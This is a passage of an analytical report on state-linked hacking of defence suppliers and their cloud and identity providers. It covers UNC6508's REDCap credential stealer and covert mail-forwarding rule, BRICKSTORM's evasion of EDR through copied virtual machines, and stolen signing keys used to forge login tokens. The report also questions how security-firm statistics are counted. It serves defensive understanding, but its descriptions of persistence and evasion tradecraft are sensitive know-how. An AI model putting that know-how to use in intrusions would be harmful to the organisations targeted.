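*Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes a campaign by UNC6508, a threat cluster that Google links to China. Its targets included clinics, universities, health regulators and military health institutions. Google found the group's malware at several organisations in the United States and Canada, and traced the break-in at one of them from September 2023 to November 2025.

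The intrusion began on a server running REDCap, a program that medical researchers use to build surveys and databases. Google could not establish how the hackers got into the server. REDCap lets administrators keep old versions running next to the current one, and the hackers probed for vulnerable old versions at several organisations, so an old version left running is the most likely way in. In February, The Hacker News (2026) had summarised an earlier Google report as saying that the group used "a REDCap exploit". In its longer account in June, Google still listed exploiting the server as the first step, but said it could not confirm this.

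Once they controlled the server, the hackers looked for the passwords of database and service accounts and installed a small program that would let them return. Three months later they added INFINITERED, malware written for REDCap. It recorded the usernames and passwords of people who logged in, encrypted them, and hid them in one of REDCap's database tables. Whenever an administrator upgraded REDCap, the malware inserted itself into the new version, so the usual fix for a vulnerable program would not have removed the intruders.

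The hackers then waited for more than a year while the malware went on collecting passwords. Google doesn't explain the delay. Some of the logins from REDCap also worked on the institution's wider network, and the hackers used them to get into an administrator account there. Google advises organisations to use different passwords on different systems and to protect administrator accounts with a second login check that phishing (tricking people into giving up their login details) cannot defeat. Either measure might have stopped the hackers here.

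The hackers used the administrator account to add a content compliance rule to the email system. Organisations use such rules to handle messages that contain certain words or number patterns, for example to stop employees from sending out confidential data. The hackers named their rule "Patroit", presumably a misspelling of "Patriot". It compared the messages that staff sent and received with a list of keywords and addresses, and sent a hidden copy of each match to a Gmail account. The hackers did not need to open individual mailboxes or put malware on laptops, and the staff would have noticed nothing. Google had not seen Chinese hackers use this technique before.

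The hackers wrote the list of search terms for their own use, so it is unusually good evidence of what they wanted. Most of the terms concerned defence and technology, including AI, uncrewed vehicles, offensive cyber programmes and Indo-Pacific command operations. The list also included the work email addresses and phone numbers of people in these fields. Several terms were misspelled, so someone probably maintained the list by hand. One of the few medical terms was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that caused an outbreak in China's Guangdong province from July 2025. If the outbreak prompted that entry, the hackers were still updating their list almost two years after the break-in.

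A medical institution is unlikely to hold command plans, and Google thinks the breadth of the list may point to victims outside medicine. The hackers may have used one list for several organisations, in which case the terms are weak evidence of what this particular institution had. Google disabled the Gmail account that received the copies but hasn't published how many messages arrived or what was in them, so it is also unclear how much the hackers got.

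The hackers accessed both the Gmail account and the administrator account only through American internet addresses, at least one of which belonged to a hijacked home router. They had obtained the Gmail account from a service that creates accounts in bulk, and used it for nothing else.

Google attributes the campaign to UNC6508 with "high confidence", citing shared servers, the same malware and similar targets. These are good evidence that one operator carried out the break-ins, but weaker evidence of who employs that operator. For that, Google relies mainly on the topics in the list and their similarity to what Chinese state hackers have sought before. It does not name an agency or company.

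### Break-ins through edge devices

UNC6508 is one of more than a dozen groups in Google's February 2026 report on the defence industrial base. The Hacker News lists the report's four themes as attacks on companies with equipment on the battlefield in Ukraine, approaches to employees and job applicants, Chinese break-ins through edge devices, and the danger to supply chains from break-ins at manufacturers.

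SecurityWeek's *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns* names UNC4841, UNC3886 and UNC5221 as China-linked groups that enter defence companies through edge devices. Google counts more than two dozen zero-days in such devices since 2020, according to Page (2026), a journalist who saw Google's report before publication. In a separate review of zero-days exploited in 2025, Google again found that Chinese groups used more than any other state's hackers. UNC5221 and UNC3886 concentrated on edge devices and security appliances.

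Ordinary monitoring misses network appliances such as firewalls and VPN gateways. Companies usually monitor their laptops and servers with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each machine that records what runs there and alerts on suspicious activity. A firewall or VPN gateway runs its manufacturer's own system, and the owner normally can't install EDR on it. Many companies also have no complete list of their appliances and do not collect the appliances' logs in one place.

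Suspicious edge devices are also difficult to investigate. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual review of the firm's investigations, explains that edge devices have little storage and have to stay switched on, so the usual examination of files is often impossible. Restarting a device can destroy evidence held only in its memory. Much of a company's traffic passes through these devices, and some intruders use the built-in diagnostic functions to copy that traffic and pick out passwords without needing malware.

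The best-documented example is BRICKSTORM, malware that Mandiant has been finding since March 2025, most often at American law firms, technology companies, and providers of software and outsourced services. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram et al., 2025) attributes it to UNC5221 and closely related clusters with suspected links to China. The hackers remained undetected for 393 days on average. Few of the victims Mandiant describes sound like defence companies, so this figure may not hold for a missile manufacturer. But a law firm or software provider may hold its customers' secrets or have access to their networks, and Yoder and colleagues think this is partly why the hackers chose such victims.

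In several cases the hackers first took over an appliance, where they probably captured passwords. They then logged in to the software that manages the company's virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer stored as files on a larger one, so whoever manages it can copy it. At least twice, the hackers copied important servers, such as the ones that check employees' passwords. They could then read the files without switching the copies on. EDR may well have been installed on those servers, but it never ran on the copies, so it could not raise an alarm.

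After one company had started its investigation, the hackers installed another version of BRICKSTORM, set to stay dormant until a date months later. A company that stopped looking after one cleanup would have missed it. Mandiant concludes that the hackers were watching the response and adapting to it.

The first break-in is usually the hardest part to reconstruct. Many companies keep their logs for 90 days, less than a quarter of the hackers' average stay, and the hackers use scripts that remove traces of their entry. Yoder and colleagues established that the hackers had used a zero-day in at least one case. In others, they found signs of the hackers on edge devices early in the intrusion, but no definite proof of how the hackers got there. UNC5221 therefore appears to prefer edge devices, but the public evidence doesn't show what share of its break-ins start there.

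Mandiant never saw the hackers use the same control server address for two victims, so defenders have to look for unusual behaviour rather than known addresses. A firewall's management address should rarely contact anything on the internet except the firewall's manufacturer, and an appliance should rarely log in to an employee's computer. In several cases, investigators found the malware in an old backup after the hackers had deleted it from the live system.

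Yoder and colleagues add that the hackers mostly copied virtual machines between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, but also in Taiwan, Singapore and Perth. They suggest using these hours when searching logs.

The known victims are probably a minority. Mandiant released a free scanner for BRICKSTORM. According to CyberScoop, the company's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, told reporters that "many" organisations would find that these hackers had broken into their systems, and that in some cases the break-in would already be over.

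Hackers also build relay networks out of other people's edge devices. In April 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and other partners warned that China-linked hackers had switched from servers they acquired one by one to large networks of hijacked routers and similar devices. The Hacker News reports that Volt Typhoon hid its origin while examining the public login pages of North American military organisations and defence contractors. Google calls this reconnaissance, which is evidence that the hackers were interested in those contractors but not that they got in.

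### Employees and smaller suppliers

Hackers can avoid a contractor's defences by targeting its staff outside work. APT5, a group linked to China, sent tailored phishing messages to current and former employees of large aerospace and defence contractors. Former employees no longer have their old company's security team watching their email, but they may still know a lot about its products and staff. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base* also mentions attacks on the personal email accounts of contractors' staff, which company security teams often can't see.

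This leaves a gap in the evidence as well as in the defences, because reports on break-ins at companies will tend to miss attacks on private accounts. If attackers learn a project's name from an engineer's private account, the employer has no log of it and may never find out. Mandiant can investigate a contractor's servers because the contractor hires it, but few individuals would hire an incident response firm.

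*Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes emails that a Chinese group sent in July 2026 to AI specialists at universities, think tanks and law firms. The sender posed first as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the foreign policy expert Heidi Crebo-Rediker. The first messages contained nothing harmful and invited recipients to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a Senate report on export controls, neither of which existed. People who replied got a link to a fake login page. The security firm Proofpoint, which investigated the emails, had earlier seen the group target defence contractors. These emails were about policy and export controls, so the hackers may have been more interested in the US government's plans than in how a military model works.

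Proofpoint found a more technical campaign a few weeks later. *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit* (Martin, 2026) reports that at least four groups, most of them linked to Chinese state intelligence, used the same kit to attack people through their web browsers. American defence contractors were among the targets. The groups had different targets, malware and control servers, but the kit's code was practically identical, down to the variable names. They may have received it from the government or a shared contractor, or bought it on a wider market. The Nanjing contractor QTFY is evidence that such suppliers exist.

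Hackers can also get around a large contractor's defences through its smaller suppliers. NDTV reports, citing The Guardian, that hackers now target small companies in European and American industrial supply chains as well as the big defence firms. Google is also concerned about manufacturers of dual-use parts, which have civilian and military uses. A company that makes valves or circuit boards may not think of itself as a defence company or pay for the level of security a defence company needs. If hackers or extortionists stop its production during a crisis, NATO countries may be unable to increase their output of weapons.

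A supplier's software can carry an attack to its military customers. In November 2026 news emerged of a break-in at Quantum Systems, a Munich company that makes drones for Ukraine and the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. Kommersant's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026), citing the Financial Times and Der Spiegel, reports that hackers placed malware on the company's server, disguised as an official update to the flight-planning software for its Vector reconnaissance drones. The malware spread to servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers before somebody discovered it during a check. Germany temporarily grounded all its Quantum Systems drones.

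Quantum Systems said that the attack had failed and that there was "no risk" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update*). Both accounts could be true if the malware reached the servers but never affected a drone. Even so, the hackers got a false update past the supplier and onto military computers, and the customer stopped flying. Software updates can also deliver AI models, although the reports on this case mention no tampering with a model. Nobody has publicly identified the hackers. Prosecutors are investigating an attack by a "hostile actor", according to the German news site inFranken.de (*Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Quantum*). Russia has an obvious motive because the company supplies Ukraine, but that does not establish that it was responsible.

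### What the counts measure

Several widely quoted figures suggest that China is responsible for most state hacking of this kind, but they all measure different things. Google ranks China first "by volume" among espionage threats to the defence industrial base. CrowdStrike (2026) attributes more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector to China-linked groups. Mandiant's annual report gives figures for espionage in general.

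| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google: China first "by volume" | Espionage intrusions at defence and aerospace organisations | Two years |
| CrowdStrike: China, over 58% | State-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology organisations | April 2025 to March 2026 |
| Mandiant: espionage, 16% | Threat clusters from any country | 2025 |
| Mandiant: 122 days | Median dwell time in espionage cases from any country | 2025 |
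| Yoder and colleagues: 393 days | Average dwell time in BRICKSTORM cases | Investigations since March 2025 |

Google gives a ranking without numbers, so China could be slightly ahead of Russia or far ahead. The unit also changes between Google's publications. In *How we’re helping democracies stay ahead of digital threats*, Google claims that China runs more "campaigns" than any other country. One campaign can include a single intrusion or hundreds, so a country could run the most campaigns without carrying out the most intrusions. The ranking also covers only espionage, so it doesn't compare Chinese spies with criminals, who also attack defence manufacturers.

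CrowdStrike's 58 per cent is more precise but concerns a different sector, technology, which includes many suppliers of cloud services and AI to the armed forces as well as thousands of firms with no military business. Each country's share also depends on what is counted. According to the same announcement, a single North Korean group, Famous Chollima, accounted for 47 per cent of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations against the sector, in which a person works inside the victim's systems instead of leaving the job to malware. That leaves at most 53 per cent for all the Chinese groups together. Famous Chollima's members apply for remote jobs under false identities, mainly to earn money for the regime, so a high count for North Korea doesn't mean it steals more technology.

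Sector labels can also understate how many defence suppliers are attacked. CrowdStrike found that extortion gangs named 572 technology organisations on their websites during the year but only nine defence organisations. However, a firm that makes parts for missiles and tractors may well be counted under manufacturing, and a firm that writes software for drones under technology.

According to Mandiant, espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the threat clusters it observed in 2025, up from 8 per cent in 2024. This share can double without espionage doubling, because it also depends on the number of other clusters. The share of financially motivated clusters fell from 55 to 41 per cent over the same period. Each cluster also counts once, whether it breaks into one company or a hundred. If analysts later find that two clusters are the same hackers and merge them, the count falls even though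 the number of intrusions hasn't changed.

The dwell times need similar care. The median for all of Mandiant's cases in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, but the median for espionage cases was 122 days. The 393 days for BRICKSTORM are an average, which a few very long cases can push up, and they come from a campaign designed to stay hidden. Dwell times are also known only for intrusions that have been found. When defenders get a new tool and discover old intrusions, the recorded times go up even if the hackers have become no better at hiding.

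Criminals are easier to count than spies because many of them tell their victims about the break-in. Attackers did so in 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand money. Spies have no reason to do this, so Mandiant's ratio of criminals to spies is probably too high, though nobody can say by how much.

Outsiders can seldom check these figures because security firms rarely name their customers and sometimes identify a victim only by its sector. In November 2026, for example, Google reported an intrusion involving an AI hacking tool but identified the victim only as part of the US aerospace sector (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). If Google and CrowdStrike both count the same unnamed victim, a reader who adds their figures will count it twice.

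The political scientists Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay raise a more basic objection in *A tale of two cybers* (2020). They argue that reports by security firms work as advertising as much as intelligence. They say firms look at only some threats and publish only some of what they find, favouring sophisticated attacks on prominent victims at both stages. Firms often ignore attacks on activists, charities and other civil society groups because these groups can't afford expensive protection.

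The researchers compared public reports by security firms with reports by independent research centres. Of 629 commercial reports, 82 (13 per cent) mentioned threats to civil society and only 22 were mainly about them, according to iGuRu (2020). The independent centres mostly wrote about civil society, but they also choose their subjects, so the comparison does not establish the true proportion of threats aimed at civil society. The researchers attribute the gap to the firms' commercial motive. Security firms may also see more attacks on companies because companies are their customers.

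Commercial reports probably exaggerate the defence industry's share of all hacking, because large contractors can pay for investigations and a Chinese break-in at a missile company is good publicity for a firm that sells security. Within the industry, attacks on small suppliers may be underreported for the same reason. A subcontractor with 20 employees, like a charity, can't afford an investigation. If hackers do concentrate on weak subcontractors, the published cases will miss many of those attacks.

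None of this means China's lead is false. Google and CrowdStrike have different customers, yet both rank China first, as do government agencies with their own sources. The bias would have to favour Chinese cases over Russian ones to produce that ranking, but the main commercial motive, to name an impressive and well-known enemy, applies about equally to both countries. Still, a firm with few customers in Ukraine would probably undercount Russian intrusions.

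### What happens to stolen material

The reports contain good evidence that hackers steal data. In several BRICKSTORM cases, they used legitimate passwords to log in to a company's internal source code repository and downloaded whole projects. They also read the email of selected developers and system administrators, whose messages could help with further hacking, and of people who worked on matters of economic or intelligence interest to China.

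How much the intruders took is often uncertain. Mandiant explains that some clear logs and disguise changes to files, which makes the theft hard to reconstruct. A company that can't prove what was stolen may have to assume the worst and say so publicly. An announcement that hackers "may have accessed" designs can therefore mean that investigators found evidence of the theft, or only that the relevant logs no longer exist.

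The reports rarely show how anyone used the stolen material. An investigator can follow a file until it leaves the victim's network, but it then usually passes through hijacked or rented machines that the investigator has no right to search. Many uses would also leave no trace that the victim could find. If Chinese engineers read about an American drone's weaknesses and adjusted a jammer to exploit them, the manufacturer would see only that the jammer worked well.

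A similar product isn't conclusive evidence of theft either. Engineers with the same task often reach similar designs, and they can learn a lot from photographs, patents and captured equipment. It may also take years to turn a stolen design into a product, and by then the victim's logs are gone.

Yoder and colleagues suggest that the BRICKSTORM hackers could study stolen source code to find new zero-days, and could use their access to service providers to reach those providers' customers. If they found zero-days this way, a theft from a technology company might lead to a break-in at a defence contractor months later, through a flaw in a product both companies use. This plausibly explains the choice of victims, but Mandiant has not published a case that traces stolen code to a new exploit and then to another victim.

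Better evidence would have to come from those who receive the stolen material, for example through an informant, an intercepted message or a leaked order from a weapons laboratory. The contracts in the i-Soon leak come closest, but they show only what Chinese state customers paid for, not what they did with it.

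## Intrusions through cloud services and identity systems

Hackers who break into the company that runs a defence contractor's email or checks its employees' logins may reach thousands of that company's other customers as well as the contractor. Armed forces and their suppliers depend on only a few such companies. In December 2022, for example, the Pentagon picked Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud work worth up to $9 billion, and all four also sell cloud services to ordinary businesses.

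### How tokens and keys work

When an employee opens her email in the cloud, the mail service sends her to the identity system, which checks her password and usually a second proof, such as a code from her phone. The identity system then issues a token, a short digital document with her name, her permissions and an expiry time, and signs it with a secret signing key. The mail service checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures. If the signature is valid and the token hasn't expired, the mailbox opens.

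People therefore log in once for many services, and the services don't have to store passwords. But a service will normally accept any token with a valid signature, whoever made it. An intruder who steals a token can use it until it expires, and the second login check doesn't stop them because the real user has already passed it. An intruder who steals the signing key can create tokens for any user the key covers, without knowing any passwords. The identity system's own records may then look normal because the intruder never logged in through it.

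Administrator accounts are valuable because they let an intruder change the system's rules, as UNC6508 did with its "Patroit" mail rule, or give new permissions to an account the intruder controls.

Programs also have identities. A company may let a backup service read all its files, and the service then uses its own key, often for months, with no human present to complete a second login check. A supplier with 500 customers may hold keys to all their networks.

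Tokens and keys like these control access to an AI-enabled defence system's training data, its trained model and the map on an officer's screen. There is no public evidence that hackers used them to copy or alter a military model in any of the following cases.

### SolarWinds, 2020

The SVR, the Russian intelligence service behind APT29, combined a supply-chain compromise with forged login tokens. Its hackers broke into SolarWinds, whose Orion software monitors computer networks, and hid malware in updates that the company sent out between March and June 2020. SolarWinds had digitally signed the updates, so customers' computers trusted them. About 18,000 customers installed an infected update, but the hackers went further into the networks of only a small fraction. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims. One was the Energy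 Department, which maintains American nuclear weapons. It said the malware had reached only its business networks.

In some of these networks, the hackers stole the signing key from the victim's identity server and used it to forge access tokens for the victim's cloud email. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft had ignored repeated warnings from one of its engineers about the weakness the hackers used. In its defence, Microsoft said the issue had received "multiple reviews".

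The security firm FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. The US government formally blamed the SVR the following April. The forged tokens worked only against the organisation whose key the hackers had stolen, so they had to repeat the theft at each victim. Chinese hackers later avoided this by using one of Microsoft's own keys.

### Storm-0558 and the stolen Microsoft key, 2023

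In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of several people who managed American relations with China, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador in Beijing, Nicholas Burns. The most detailed account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts. It counts 22 organisations and more than 500 people as victims, and reports that the hackers stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the Board considers it affiliated with the Chinese state. Most of the named victims worked on diplomacy or trade, but one, Congressman Don Bacon, sat on the House Armed Services Committee.

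The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

The hackers could use an old consumer key against government email because Microsoft had started to publish the keys for consumer and business accounts in one list, without properly updating the code that was supposed to tell them apart. The business email service therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, so the hackers could open "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

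The State Department was the first to notice the break-in, on 15 June. Its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence. Most of the other victims learned of the break-in only from Microsoft. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs at no extra charge. Microsoft had already agreed in July 2023 to make more of them free.

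Microsoft's teams examined 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 the company said they had most probably found it in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails. By November it had told the Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct its public statement until 12 March 2024. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the key was stolen, and that the hackers might have taken others.

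Microsoft's best lead on the theft of the key is an intrusion in 2021. It believes the hackers had infected the laptop of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company it bought in 2020. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login. The hackers captured a token from the laptop, entered Microsoft's network as the engineer, and looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft gave the Board no specific evidence connecting this intrusion to the theft.

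The extent of the access the key gave is also disputed. The known victims had email stolen, but the security firm Wiz argued in July 2023 that the key could have given access to other Microsoft applications as well. Microsoft called many of Wiz's claims speculative.

The Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, partly because other large cloud companies already had protections that Microsoft lacked. These findings carry more weight than most reports by security firms because the Board interviewed 20 organisations and Microsoft cooperated fully. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members while they were studying Salt Typhoon.

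An older case has a clearer link to the defence industry. According to the Board, industry researchers connect Storm-0558 with a 2011 theft from RSA, whose SecurID devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. RSA later confirmed that intruders had used the stolen information in an attack on the American weapons maker Lockheed Martin, which said it had stopped them. This is one of the few public cases in which data from an identity supplier is confirmed to have helped hackers attack a defence contractor.

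### The SVR in Microsoft's corporate email, 2023–24

In late November 2023 the SVR's hackers, whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, began attacking Microsoft by password spraying, which means trying the same common passwords on one account after another. To avoid detection, they targeted a limited number of accounts and made few attempts. They got into an account in an old test environment which, according to iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft*, had no second login check.

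The test environment contained a forgotten application with high-level permissions in Microsoft's corporate network. According to Microsoft, the hackers used it to give their own applications permission to open corporate mailboxes. They sent their traffic through home internet connections that ordinary people were also using.

Microsoft detected the hackers on 12 January 2024. They had read a small percentage of corporate accounts, including those of senior managers and security and legal staff. TechTarget's *Microsoft: Legacy account hacked by Russian APT had no MFA* reports that they initially wanted to find out what Microsoft knew about them. Learning which of their methods Microsoft could recognise would have helped them in later operations against any target.

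The damage was greater than Microsoft first reported. In March 2024 it announced that the hackers had also reached internal systems and source code repositories, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*. The stolen messages included correspondence with civilian federal agencies, according to an analysis by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Some customers had emailed passwords or keys to Microsoft, which the hackers then tried to use. In April the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered the affected agencies to search the stolen correspondence for passwords and keys and replace any they found.

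A government agency could therefore protect its own network perfectly and still lose a password it had sent to its supplier. The order covered only civilian agencies, so it provides no evidence either way about losses at the Pentagon.

### Silk Typhoon and the IT suppliers, 2024–25

Silk Typhoon, the Chinese group that the FBI connects with two freelancers, has used access keys stolen from technology companies to enter their customers' networks. Since late 2024, Microsoft (2025) has seen it use keys from cloud software providers, cloud data management companies and makers of software that protects administrator passwords. Inside the customers' networks, it reset administrator accounts, created new users, collected data and deleted the logs of its actions.

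In the cloud, the group often took over an application that the victim had already approved. The hackers added their own password to it, then used its existing permissions to download email and files. An employee who checked the list of approved applications would have seen no new entries. When the hackers created a new application, they usually gave it a name that sounded like part of Office 365. Microsoft advises customers to look for new passwords on old applications and to remove permissions that an application no longer needs.

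The group also searched public websites such as GitHub for company passwords that employees had posted by mistake, and some of them still worked.

Microsoft lists defence among the sectors that Silk Typhoon targets, but the customers the group reached with the stolen keys were mostly state and local governments and IT companies. Much of the data it sought concerned US government policy and law enforcement investigations. The campaign is therefore stronger evidence that the method would work against defence suppliers than that the group stole from them. Microsoft also says nobody has observed the group directly targeting Microsoft's own cloud services, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so a year after the Board's report.

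The best-known break-in of this kind hit the US Treasury in December 2024. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), hackers linked to China stole a security key from BeyondTrust, a company that provided remote technical support to the department. They used it to get into employees' workstations and read unclassified documents. SecurityWeek's *China Hackers Behind US Treasury Breach Caught Targeting IT Supply Chain* links the case to Silk Typhoon. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Yin KeCheng, a freelance hacker, over the break-in.

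### SharePoint and F5

Organisations that run their own servers instead of using the cloud are also exposed, because they still depend on suppliers' software. In July 2025, three groups linked to China exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, on servers that customers ran themselves. Two of the groups were Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, which correspond roughly to APT27 and APT31. The House Homeland Security Committee counts more than 400 victims, including the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The hackers often copied cryptographic keys from the servers, which let them return even after the owner had installed Microsoft's fix, unless the owner also replaced the keys.

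Microsoft has since found many more flaws in SharePoint. In a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished in August 2026, Renee Dudley describes an internal Microsoft presentation about Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 alone, the model found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint. A fix protects customers only once they install it, and many organisations that run their own servers are slow to do so.

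The theft from F5, which the company disclosed in October 2025, could lead to similar attacks. F5 makes BIG-IP appliances, which direct traffic to an organisation's applications and often handle logins. A state-backed group had long-term access to F5's network and stole source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet made public. That information would save hackers much of the work of finding a zero-day. CISA told federal agencies that this posed an "unacceptable risk". Press reports blamed China, but the House committee noted that autumn that the theft had not been officially attributed.

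### What the 2026 figures measure

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) finds that hackers got in through identity problems, such as stolen passwords and tokens, in 83 per cent of the incidents that Google's investigators handled in major clouds and online business software during the second half of 2025. In 21 per cent, they abused a trusted relationship with another company. For example, one group stole the tokens of the sales chat tool Salesloft Drift and used them to copy customer records from many of the businesses that had installed it.

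The same report's figures for Google's own cloud seem to contradict this. Flaws in other companies' software accounted for 44.5 per cent of break-ins there and weak or missing passwords for 27.2 per cent, whereas software flaws accounted for 2 per cent of the investigators' cases. The two sets of figures cover different victims. Organisations hire the investigators after a serious incident, often one involving several cloud companies, while the Google Cloud figures cover a sample of activity on one platform, including attacks by criminals who hijack machines to mine cryptocurrency. The investigators' figures are probably closer to what a defence supplier faces from spies, although they also include many criminal cases.

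Google writes that software flaws rose from 2.9 per cent in the first half of the year. But it gives the same starting figure for a narrower category, flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, so the true increase may be smaller.

The report mentions spies mainly as examples. A cluster linked to UNC5221 spent at least 18 months collecting source code from one victim without being noticed. An Iranian group used stolen VPN passwords to stay in another network for more than two years and took almost a terabyte of proprietary data.

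### Engineers in China and the Pentagon's cloud

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade. The Pentagon required anyone handling its sensitive data to be an American citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft got around this with "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances who entered the engineers' commands.

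An engineer in China would file a request for work such as fixing a bug or updating a firewall. An escort accepted the request and met the engineer in a video call. The engineer then sent the commands, and the escort copied them into the Pentagon's system. One contractor had about 50 escorts, who dealt with Microsoft's China-based staff hundreds of times a month. It advertised the job from $18 an hour and required a security clearance but no programming skills. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have "no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious.

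The work involved data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the Pentagon's levels for sensitive but unclassified information, including material that directly supports military operations.

Microsoft replied that its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems", that it trained the escorts, and that it reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox. This is compatible with ProPublica's findings, since an engineer doesn't need direct access if an escort enters the commands. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the system, argued that audit logs and other controls left minimal risk. Logs help investigators afterwards, but they may not stop a harmful command in time.

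Microsoft also said it had told the government about the arrangement. But the security plan it had given the Pentagon, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers. Microsoft later confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud service for other parts of the government, ProPublica reported.

The escort system created an opportunity for intrusion, but ProPublica did not identify any attack that came through it and wrote that it is difficult to know whether one ever happened. The main concern is that Chinese law gives the authorities broad powers to collect data, and an engineer in China could hardly refuse a request from the security services. That makes the arrangement dangerous, but it doesn't justify listing it as a Chinese hacking operation.

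Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Pentagon systems in July 2025. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a formal "letter of concern" to the company, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code that the Pentagon didn't know about, according to ProPublica. Pentagon rules issued in September limit the work to people from "non-adversarial countries", require the escorts who supervise them to understand the technology, and require logs that identify the engineer and the escort and record every command, ProPublica reported. Supervised engineers in India or Europe can therefore still do the work.

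Congress wrote the ban into law in December 2025. According to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), the ban covers indirect access and applies even when an American supervises the work, which rules out using escorts for people from the listed countries. Asia Times lists those countries as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Summaries of the law differ on whom it bans. GovWin writes that it applies to citizens of these countries, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located there. Dudley and Burke's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (2025) also refers to people based there. The difference affects whether the ban covers a Chinese engineer living in Virginia or an American living in Shanghai.

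### What separate military clouds protect against

Military organisations can rent clouds with different degrees of separation from outside networks. The Pentagon allows sensitive unclassified data in government clouds, which have tighter rules on staff and location but remain connected to the internet. Secret data goes in Impact Level 6 clouds, which connect only to classified networks. A disconnected cloud runs on equipment at the customer's site and needs no link to the company that built it.

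| Type of cloud | Connection | A key stolen from the commercial cloud | A tampered update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Internet | May open many customers' accounts | Can arrive automatically |
| Government, unclassified | Internet, with restrictions | Should fail if keys and checks are truly separate | Can arrive automatically |
| Classified | Classified networks only | Useless from the internet | Has to pass a transfer check |
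| Disconnected | Customer's own network | Useless from the internet | Has to pass a transfer check |

Designating a cloud service for government use offers limited protection by itself. The State Department had a Microsoft licence meant for government agencies, but Storm-0558's forged tokens still worked there. Government clouds also tend to run much of the same software as commercial ones, so they can share the same flaws.

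Customers often have to trust official reviewers to check the separation, and that process can fail. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”*, report that in 2024 federal reviewers complained that Microsoft had not properly documented the security of one of its biggest cloud products. For years it had failed to explain fully how it protected sensitive data moving between servers. The government approved the product even though the reviewers could not vouch for it. Without proper documentation, buyers can't tell whether a product is secure.

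Classified and disconnected clouds block far more of these attacks. A hacker on the internet can't reach the login page, so stolen passwords, forged tokens and password spraying all fail unless the hacker first finds a way into the closed network. Silk Typhoon's method also fails if no outside supplier has a working connection to the cloud.

These clouds still need software from outside. If a closed network had installed an infected SolarWinds update, the malware would have got in but could not have contacted its control server over the internet. This would make spying difficult, but sabotage malware may not need instructions. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges at a site without an internet connection. Transfer checks look for known malware and valid signatures, and SolarWinds' infected updates had valid signatures. The checks also delay updates, so a closed system may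 run with a known flaw for longer than a commercial one.

Cleared staff also remain a risk. An administrator of a classified cloud can have as much power over accounts as an administrator of a commercial one, so a corrupt employee or stolen login inside the closed network can still expose many units at once.

A closed cloud does not protect a model from tampering that happened earlier, while developers were training it on ordinary networks. If an intruder altered the training data at that stage, a scanner for malicious code would probably miss the change, because a trained model consists mostly of numbers.

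## Intrusions into military networks

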